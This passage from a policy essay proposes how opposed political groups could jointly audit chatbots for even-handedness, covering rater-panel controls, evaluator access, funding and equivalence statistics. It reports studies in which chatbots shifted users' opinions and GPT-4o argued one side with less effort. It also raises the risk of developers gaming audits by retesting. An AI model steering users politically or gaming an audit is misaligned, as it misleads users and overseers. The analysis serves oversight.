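| Dishonest panel | 18 of 20 (90%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 10 points |

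Even an honest panel will make some mistakes, because its members have strong views. The groups could agree in advance to replace any panel that flags ten or more of the equally good pairs. An honest panel with a 15% error rate would flag that many by chance in only about one in 4,000 audits. The progressive panel would face the same test with pairs that favour the right.

The control pairs also show how to read the panel's verdicts on the chatbot. If h is the share of slanted pairs that the panel catches and e is its error rate on equally good pairs, then:

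true share of slanted pairs = (share flagged − e) / (h − e)

Suppose the honest panel flags 24% of the chatbot's real pairs. The estimate is then (0.24 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15), or 12%. The dishonest panel would flag about 91% of the same pairs, and the formula would again give 12%. The dishonest panel still needs replacing because small errors in e change its estimate a lot. If e were 2 points lower than measured, the honest panel's estimate would rise from 12% to 14%, but the dishonest panel's would rise from 12% to 27%. Twenty control pairs are far too few to measure e that precisely.

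A panel could judge obvious controls honestly and lie about everything else, so the planted slants should be mild, and the arbiter should build the controls from answers in the tested chatbot's own style. This makes cheating harder but doesn't rule it out, because raters who mark only the closest cases against the chatbot would look much like honest people with a strong opinion.

### A veto for each side, or one average?

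The groups also have to decide how to combine the two panels' results. They could average the two scores, or give each side a veto by requiring the chatbot to pass with both panels. In the table, the score is the share of pairs that a panel considers equal, and the pass mark is 85%.

| Situation | Left panel | Right panel | Average | Averaged rule | Veto rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed model, honest panels | 90% | 88% | 89% | Pass | Pass |
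| Model that favours the left, honest panels | 98% | 74% | 86% | Pass | Fail |
| Even-handed model, dishonest right panel | 90% | 10% | 50% | Fail | Fail |

The averaged rule gives the wrong result in the second row because the left panel's high score offsets the right panel's low one. A conservative group would have no reason to sign an agreement that allowed this. Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the right panel in that row lowered its score from 74% to 70%, the average would drop to 84% and the model would fail. The left panel could respond by raising its score to 100%.

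Under the veto rule, the left panel can't rescue the model by inflating its score, but one dishonest panel can fail any model. The third row shows that averaging doesn't prevent this either. A veto is therefore the better choice if a panel must pass the control test before its verdict counts. When a panel fails that test, the arbiter should recruit a new one from the same side, because ignoring the missing verdict would let the other side decide alone.

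A veto also means a chatbot can fail because honest people disagree about what good help is. The published result should include both panels' scores, so readers can distinguish a model that both sides rejected from one that narrowly failed with one side.

### Access inside the company

For the ten steps, the developer has to do little more than let the auditors use many accounts. But auditors can't check some clauses of a specification from outside the company. To learn whether a company told its raters to reward one side, auditors have to read the rater guidelines, the unpublished parts of the system prompt and the filter rules.

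Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators into their offices in late 2026. These evaluators study safety risks rather than politics, but opposed groups could ask for similar terms for a joint audit. Some of those terms would need to be stricter.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced models. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees received company equipment and the use of internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within them.

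That last power mattered when METR reported on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic left METR's conclusions intact but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

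A progressive who distrusts a conservative auditor, or the reverse, is unlikely to accept the auditor's conclusions without seeing the evidence. Developers have a weaker case for keeping political material secret from competitors, since a competitor gains little technical advantage from knowing how raters should score an essay on abortion. The audit contract could limit redactions to security and personal data, let the arbiter decide disputes, and allow one inspector from each side to read the unredacted text.

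OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and selected internal evaluations, and says this isn't comparable to employee-level access. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), he still welcomes the programme, partly because nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

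Several of OpenAI's terms would cause problems in a political audit. Transluce's embedded staff need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for conflicts of interest. A company could use the same power to reject anyone from MRC or anyone who has worked for a Democratic campaign, but a joint audit needs partisans. The company should be able to refuse someone for security reasons, but each group's politics should be a reason to include it.

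Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If an employee said that managers had asked for answers more favorable to one party, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. That is better than silence, but each side could still imagine what the employee had said.

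Other terms are worth copying:

- Transluce will report which access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions.
- OpenAI may not ask Apollo for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work in public, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency".
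- Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the unredacted findings.

The committee is still part of the organisation being examined, so political opponents would probably want the arbiter to take the committee's role. Transluce's agreement also forbids publishing results about internal-only models, but that would hardly matter here because a neutrality claim is about the product the public uses.

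### Who pays for it?

A joint audit needn't be expensive. At the PARETO survey's rates of pay, each short answer a participant reads costs about 56 to 75 cents. With 400 real pairs, 60 control pairs and 30 raters per pair, the panels would read 27,600 answers, which would cost roughly $15,500 to $21,000. Full-length essays would cost more. The audit could save time by asking fewer questions, since Stray and colleagues found that ratings on their seven statements about approval, fairness, trust and similar qualities were closely related.

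Staff time would cost more than the panels. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, or about 28 weeks of one person's work. If a joint audit took as much work, at an assumed $4,000 a week, labour would cost about $110,000. Large developers could easily afford this, as could many foundations.

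Finding funding that doesn't discredit the result is the harder problem. In its announcement, Anthropic lists independence among the things evaluators need and says they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR and Transluce accept no payment for their work inside the companies, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models and OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs. The companies therefore don't control the evaluators' salaries, but someone else has to pay them.

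Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, its first embedded evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool, so the two depend on each other commercially. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. It has set 15 December 2026 as the target date for a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

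Government money is less suitable for a neutrality audit than for a safety audit. The party in power has a stake in the result, and the current administration has made its definition of neutrality a condition of federal contracts. Progressives would distrust an audit funded by this administration, and conservatives would have the same reason to distrust one funded by its successor. Donations to each group would avoid relying on the government, but a donor may expect a particular finding.

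A pooled fund looks more promising. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund. The first money would come through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The plan argues that philanthropy has filled part of the funding gap but is too unpredictable to support regular assessments. For a joint audit, the fund would have to pay both groups the same fixed amount whatever they found, and someone other than the companies would have to choose the auditors. The fund could hold back the last instalment until each group had signed the results or submitted a dissent, so either side would lose money by walking out.

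## Can equal procedure be certified when equal outcomes are disputed?

Opposed groups could certify that a chatbot applies the same rules to both sides' requests, even if they disagree about what effect it should have on voters. They couldn't honestly promise that neither side will lose support. Political philosophers have long argued about a similar choice for governments, and most who defend neutrality have abandoned equal effects as a goal.

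### Neutral aims and neutral effects

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls distinguished two kinds of government neutrality. Neutrality of aim means the government doesn't aim to favour one religion or way of life over another. Neutrality of effect means its laws don't make any of them more likely to gain followers, unless the government offsets the advantage. Rawls accepted a form of neutrality of aim and dismissed neutrality of effect as impracticable. Some strict religious communities will lose members in a country with free speech and compulsory schooling, even if no lawmaker wishes them harm.

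The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka argued in *Liberal Individualism and Liberal Neutrality* (1989) that liberals have no reason to want equal effects. People who can freely compare ways of life will abandon the ones they find unattractive, and a government could keep all ways of life equally popular only by interfering with those choices. Kymlicka therefore understands liberal neutrality as neutrality of justification, which means the reasons for a law mustn't assume that one way of life is better than another.

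Joseph Raz, a critic of liberal neutrality, understood neutrality in terms of effects. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he described a neutral party as one that does its best to help or hinder both sides equally. This is close to ordinary usage. If a country sells weapons to both sides in a war at the same price, but only one side can afford them, few people would call the country neutral. Raz thought governments should promote good ways of living, so he didn't conclude that they should equalise effects.

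Procedural neutrality in a chatbot differs somewhat from neutrality of aim, because a developer with partisan motives could still apply the same rules to everyone, and a well-meaning developer could fail to. Auditors can therefore assess procedural neutrality without establishing the developer's motives, which they can rarely do.

Critics of equal procedure reasonably reply that whoever writes the rules can choose ones that suit them. In 1961 the US Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law that closed most shops on Sundays. Orthodox Jewish shopkeepers, who also closed on Saturdays, lost two days of trade a week, while their Christian competitors lost one. Kymlicka himself later made a similar argument about official languages and public holidays. A government has to choose some, and it usually chooses those of the majority.

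A rule for chatbots can work the same way. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) lists a proposal from a 2023 public forum that chatbots should cite only peer-reviewed science and major press outlets. The proposal names no party, but conservatives who distrust universities and national newspapers would expect it to disadvantage them.

Auditors can partly check whether a rule biases a model by running the model with and without it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes such a test on Grok, which generated contextual claims that leaned pro-life. The researchers removed Grok's guidelines one at a time. Only one guideline significantly increased both of the biases they measured, and without it neither bias was statistically significant.

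Writing the rules jointly also helps. Stray and colleagues defend balanced approval partly by appealing to Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that people should choose principles without knowing their own position in society. But campaign groups know their position fairly well and could test a draft rule on today's models before signing it.

### Does an even-handed model have even effects?

No experiment so far has shown that a model shifts opinions even when it treats both sides alike. Several have found that models shift opinions without being told to persuade, but none of the researchers had first established that the model was treating both sides alike.

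*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng et al., 2024), a University of Washington study, comes closest because it included a deliberately neutral chatbot. In the study, 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without being told which. (Jillian Fisher also led the later paper arguing that full neutrality is impossible.) Participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics, used the chatbot to learn about them, and then answered again. One was a topic conservatives tend to support, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve, and the other was one liberals tend to support, such as the Lacey Act, a law against wildlife trafficking.

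On the topics that liberals support, the conservative chatbot roughly quadrupled the odds of a more conservative shift among both Democrats and Republicans, compared with the neutral chatbot (coefficients of 1.44 and 1.42). The liberal chatbot had no detectable extra effect on these topics, apparently because the neutral one had already moved both groups to the left.

That neutral chatbot had scored as centrist on the Political Compass quiz and had declined to take a stance on 76% of the quiz's statements. A tester who relied on the quiz would have approved it. But the shift doesn't prove that the chatbot was slanted. Every participant used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't separate the chatbot's influence from the effect of learning about the topic. Someone who learns what the Lacey Act does may support it even if the chatbot doesn't favor it.

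The slanted chatbots also affected decisions. When participants played a mayor dividing a city budget, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot moved 5.7 percentage points away from education and added 5.5 to veterans' services. Republicans who used the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and added 5.0 to education. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that noticing the bias protected people, although they warn that their sample may have been too small to detect such an effect.

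*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), a study of the 2024 presidential race, is often cited as an example of unintended persuasion. The researchers recruited 935 registered American voters, 695 of whom had five exchanges with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo about Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies. The models weren't asked to persuade anyone, but Biden's lead in the sample grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. About a fifth of Trump's supporters became less firm in their support, and 24% of the neutral voters moved towards Biden, while Biden's supporters barely changed.

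Those models weren't even-handed, however. The 18 models that Potter and colleagues tested refused to answer 35.6% of questions about the harm done by Biden's policies and 16.9% of the same questions about Trump's. The experiment therefore shows what slanted models can do, and an audit of refusals would have detected the slant. All three models in the experiment are also several generations old.

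Newer trials have found smaller shifts. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues gave 1,912 Americans summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968, some from Wikipedia and others written by GPT-4o. Readers of GPT-4o's default summaries gave slightly more liberal opinions on related issues than Wikipedia readers did, averaging 3.57 compared with 3.47 on a five-point scale. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell calls such effects modest but thinks they could compound in people who use chatbots often.

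Nobody has shown that Wikipedia, the comparison here, is a neutral baseline. A progressive could describe the same result as Wikipedia making readers slightly more conservative.

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) tested opposing instructions directly. In the study, 616 people in Britain rated feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. The researchers told GPT-4o to maintain one position, told it to maintain the opposite position, or gave it no instruction about a position.

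| Instruction to GPT-4o | Shift compared with the control group | Conversations in which it introduced evidence | Conversations in which it engaged with the user's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | −0.96 | 98% | 85% |
| No position | −0.37 | 73% | 74% |
| Feminism has gone too far | +0.38 | 88% | 52% |

The two instructions were symmetrical but had unequal effects. GPT-4o also put less effort into one side. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, it engaged with only 24.5% of the users who disagreed. The unequal effects could come from this difference in effort, a shortage of good arguments on one side, or both. Participants found GPT-4o about equally persuasive in all three conditions, so asking users wouldn't have revealed the difference.

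A direct test would start with a model that had passed a joint audit. Researchers would randomly assign people on each side to use it or do something else, then compare how far the two sides' opinions moved.

### Why the same treatment can move one side more

Suppose 1,000 people support a new tax on large inheritances and 1,000 oppose it. Among the opponents, 400 wrongly believe their families would have to pay. Among the supporters, 100 wrongly believe the tax would pay off the national debt. A chatbot gives all 2,000 people the same accurate answer, everyone who was mistaken learns the truth, and one in ten of them changes sides. The supporters gain 40 people and lose 10, so the tax now leads by 1,030 to 970.

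The chatbot treated everyone identically. To keep the sides level, it would have had to leave 300 of the opponents mistaken.

This worry applies in practice because real chatbots can inform people. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested this in randomised trials in Britain, reported in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. The UK AI Security Institute, where most of them work, reports that people who researched a topic with a chatbot learned almost exactly as much as those who used a search engine. This was true for all four political issues, even when the researchers had prompted the chatbot to be more persuasive.

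People on different sides also start with different errors. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 Americans talked for ten minutes with a chatbot that played a typical member of the opposing party. Democrats and Republicans both came to see each other more accurately and more warmly, and the gains were larger for people who had been more mistaken. Warmth rose by 0.46 standard deviations among Democrats and 0.29 among Republicans, although the chatbot had the same kind of instructions for both.

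Lopsided evidence causes the same conflict when users ask for advocacy. If a model writes the best honest essays it can for and against the claim that humans are causing global warming, the essay in favor will have far more evidence to cite and will probably persuade more readers.

Trust also affects how much a model's answers persuade people. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions in an experiment with 2,144 Americans. Warning people that it was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. If conservatives hear such warnings more often than liberals do, the same answer will probably persuade them less.

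Even people who want equal outcomes must decide what should be equal. They could ask for no net change in opinion, equally persuasive essays for each side, or equal gains in knowledge. In the inheritance-tax example, a chatbot that caused no net change in opinion would have corrected all the mistaken supporters but only a quarter of the mistaken opponents. They could also ask for equal approval, but the PARETO survey found that approval is uneven on some issues even for balanced answers.

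Hewitt and colleagues avoid choosing a direction by asking whether a chatbot changes minds the way a deliberative poll does. They had 4,088 Americans use six models, and most participants discussed one of 12 policy topics. The average shifts resembled those in earlier polls, where citizens discussed the same proposals with each other (p = 0.02 for the questions on US policy). The polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, but the chatbots didn't. This standard could help separate learning from manipulation, but it allows one party to move further than the other, so passing it wouldn't certify equal effects.

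### Showing that a gap is small enough

An auditor who finds no significant difference between two sides hasn't shown that the model treats them equally. Suppose a model refuses only the right's request in 14 of 400 matched pairs and only the left's in 10. The refusal gap is 1 percentage point, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.41, so chance could easily explain it. But the 90% confidence interval runs from −1 to +3 points, so the data are also compatible with a gap of 3 points.

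Published findings of "no effect" need the same caution. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) found that an AI assistant improved political conversations without changing people's policy positions. This is evidence of equal effects only if the study could have detected a change large enough to matter. The risk is clearer in a study by Shu and colleagues, where GPT-4o's default summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives considered separately, but did have a significant effect on all readers combined. The researchers went further than most by running Bayesian analyses, which found moderate support for the null results within each group.

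An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor assumes that the gap is at least as large as the equivalence margin, and the model passes only if the data rule this out in both directions. To test this, the auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap and checks that it lies entirely within the margin. This is the same as running two tests, each with a 5% error rate, one for a gap against the left and one for a gap against the right.

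The number of pairs the auditor needs, when the true gap is zero, is roughly:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × m / d²

Here m is the share of mismatched pairs, in which the model refuses only one of the two requests, and d is the margin. The value z₁ comes from the error rate and z₂ from the power, which is the chance that a model with no gap passes. With a 5% error rate and 90% power, both are 1.645, because a model with no gap could fail by chance in either direction. If mismatches occur in 6% of pairs and the margin is 2 points, then:

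n = (1.645 + 1.645)² × 0.06 / 0.02² ≈ 1,620 pairs

A model with no gap would pass this test nine times in ten, and a model with a gap of exactly 2 points would pass one time in twenty. The joint audit sketched earlier, with 400 sealed pairs, is too small for this margin. With 6% mismatches, its confidence interval would extend just over 2 points in each direction, so even a model with a measured gap of zero wouldn't pass.

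The required number changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1,620 |
| Mismatches in 4% of pairs, the limit in the draft specification | 1,080 |
| Nine related pairs per topic, with a correlation of 0.1 between them | 2,920 |
| A true gap of 1 point instead of zero | 5,130 |
| A margin of 1 point instead of 2 | 6,490 |

A developer whose model has a small but tolerable gap therefore needs a much larger test to be confident of passing. With 1,620 pairs, a model with a true gap of 1 point would fail about half the time, although it meets the standard.

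Limits for individual topics also require many pairs. The draft specification allows a gap of 5 points on any named topic, which takes about 260 pairs per topic to check. But if there are 20 topics and an unbiased model has a 90% chance of passing each one, it has only a 12% chance of passing them all. Raising its chance of passing all 20 to 90% would take about 470 pairs per topic, or 9,400 in total. This is probably practical if an AI model identifies the refusals and people check a sample, but much less so if human panels have to read everything.

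Developers could also exploit the 5% error rate by repeating the test. A model with a gap of exactly 2 points has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. Auditors should therefore register every attempt in advance and publish the failures.

Statistics can't determine how large the margin should be. If a million people on each side make one such request each, a 2-percentage-point gap in refusal rates means 20,000 more refusals for one side. Groups will disagree about whether that is negligible.

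Auditors could run an equivalence test on opinions too. To show that a chatbot's effects on two sides differ by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, with the same error rate and power, they would need about 17,300 people for a single issue, divided between the chatbot and a control group on each side. If they also measured opinions beforehand, and those opinions were as stable as in Frantzi and colleagues' control group (r = 0.94), about 2,000 people could be enough. University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes a far larger study, with nearly 77,000 participants. The main obstacle to certifying equal outcomes is disagreement about which outcome should be equal, and about whether a model that informs people would fail.

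### How long a result stays valid

An audit result can go out of date within weeks. *Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT* reports that the version of 9 January 2023 scored about 30% left-wing on one quiz, while the version of 1 March scored 2.8% right-wing. The researchers suspected that an update explained the difference, but they couldn't check because the January version was no longer available by May.

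Updates can also change whom a model favours. Timoneda found that Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. A buyer of Grok 4.3 would therefore have learned very little from a certificate for Grok 3.

A neutrality claim already lapses under the draft specification when the model or its settings change. A certificate also needs a fixed end date, because political issues change even when the model doesn't. Hewitt and colleagues left immigration out of their experiment because the relevant information had changed within a few years. Six months would be a reasonable limit, though groups might want a shorter one before an election.

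Experiments on opinions are even harder to keep current. By the time Frantzi and colleagues published their results, OpenAI had retired the version of GPT-4o they had tested. A certificate of equal outcomes would often apply to a product that was no longer available.

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) also found that ChatGPT adapts its answers to the political views it infers a user holds, so one test account doesn't represent every user. Auditors could test new accounts, accounts with a liberal history and accounts with a conservative history, and require the model to pass with each type. At 1,620 pairs of answers per type, this would take 4,860 pairs, though all three types could use the same prompts.

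The joint audit's sealed questions become public after the test, so a company that fails can contest them, which it couldn't do with the GSA's undisclosed benchmarks.

This approach uses up questions quickly. Once auditors send a prompt to a public chatbot, the developer may have a record of it, so the prompt is no longer reliably secret. Certifying a chatbot every month would use 19,440 pairs a year. Shorter tests for minor updates would use fewer pairs, but they couldn't support the same 2-point margin.

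### What happened when the government enforced balance?

The United States once required political balance from broadcasters. Under the fairness doctrine, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) introduced in 1949, licensed radio and television stations had to cover controversial public issues and present contrasting views, though they didn't have to give each view equal time. According to Free Systems, part of the reasoning was that broadcast frequencies were scarce, so the market couldn't guarantee that people would hear all the relevant arguments.

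Supporters of the doctrine can cite WLBT, a Mississippi television station that promoted segregation and kept opposing views off the air. Black residents and the United Church of Christ challenged the station's licence, partly on grounds of fairness, and its owner eventually lost it. The town had few stations, so viewers could hardly have found the missing views on another channel.

Critics argue that the doctrine reduced political speech. A station that broadcast a controversial programme might have to give airtime to opposing views, so a cautious manager had a reason to avoid the subject. Partisans could also use complaints against their opponents, as Democrats did with right-wing radio programmes in the 1960s.

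The FCC repealed the doctrine in 1987, arguing in part that new technology had given Americans many more sources of news. Political talk radio, much of it conservative, grew quickly afterwards. This fits the theory that the doctrine had been suppressing speech but doesn't prove it, because music was moving from AM to FM around the same time, which left AM stations in need of other programmes. The doctrine was also meant to help each listener hear more views, and the growth in political programmes doesn't show that they did.

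Like the cautious station managers, a chatbot developer could respond to compulsory balance by avoiding controversy. If its model refused every political request, the refusal gap between the two sides would be zero. A neutrality certificate should therefore require a minimum rate of useful answers to harmless requests from each side.

The scarcity argument is weaker for chatbots because users can switch between them in seconds, although few companies can afford to build a leading model. Free Systems also notes that AI companies are more like authors than curators of other people's content, which strengthens the free-speech objection to enforced balance. A voluntary certificate from private groups avoids most of that objection, but the objection would return if officials required companies to have the certificate to do business.

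### A certificate that both sides could sign

Equal procedure can be certified while people dispute outcomes, provided that the groups agree on the rules and margin before the test and limit the claim to what they measured. For a hypothetical chatbot, the certificate could read:

> Tested in US English with its published settings, the named version refused only the right's request in 34 of 1,620 held-out pairs and only the left's in 26. The refusal gap was 0.5 percentage points (90% confidence interval −0.3 to 1.3), within the agreed margin of 2. Panels from each side separately passed its answers for even-handedness. It gave useful answers to at least 95% of harmless requests from each side, and it met the same limits on accounts with liberal and conservative histories. This was its first attempt at the test, which excluded the disputed topics listed below. The groups did not test effects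 on opinions or votes. The certificate lapses after six months, or sooner if the developer changes the model, system prompt or filters.

A conservative and a progressive could both sign this certificate while disagreeing about whether the chatbot is good for democracy. Someone who thinks neutrality means equal effects could accept every sentence in it and still refuse to call the chatbot neutral. The company's advertisements should therefore use the certificate's wording, such as "equal treatment of matched requests", instead of shortening it to "politically neutral".

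Experiments on opinions would still be useful as a warning. If a certified chatbot moved voters as far as the models in Potter and colleagues' study did, the losing side would have good reason to ask whether the agreed rules favoured its opponents. The groups could then examine the conversations to see whether people had learned something true or the model had steered them in a way the test missed. If it had steered them, the groups should change the rules before issuing another certificate.
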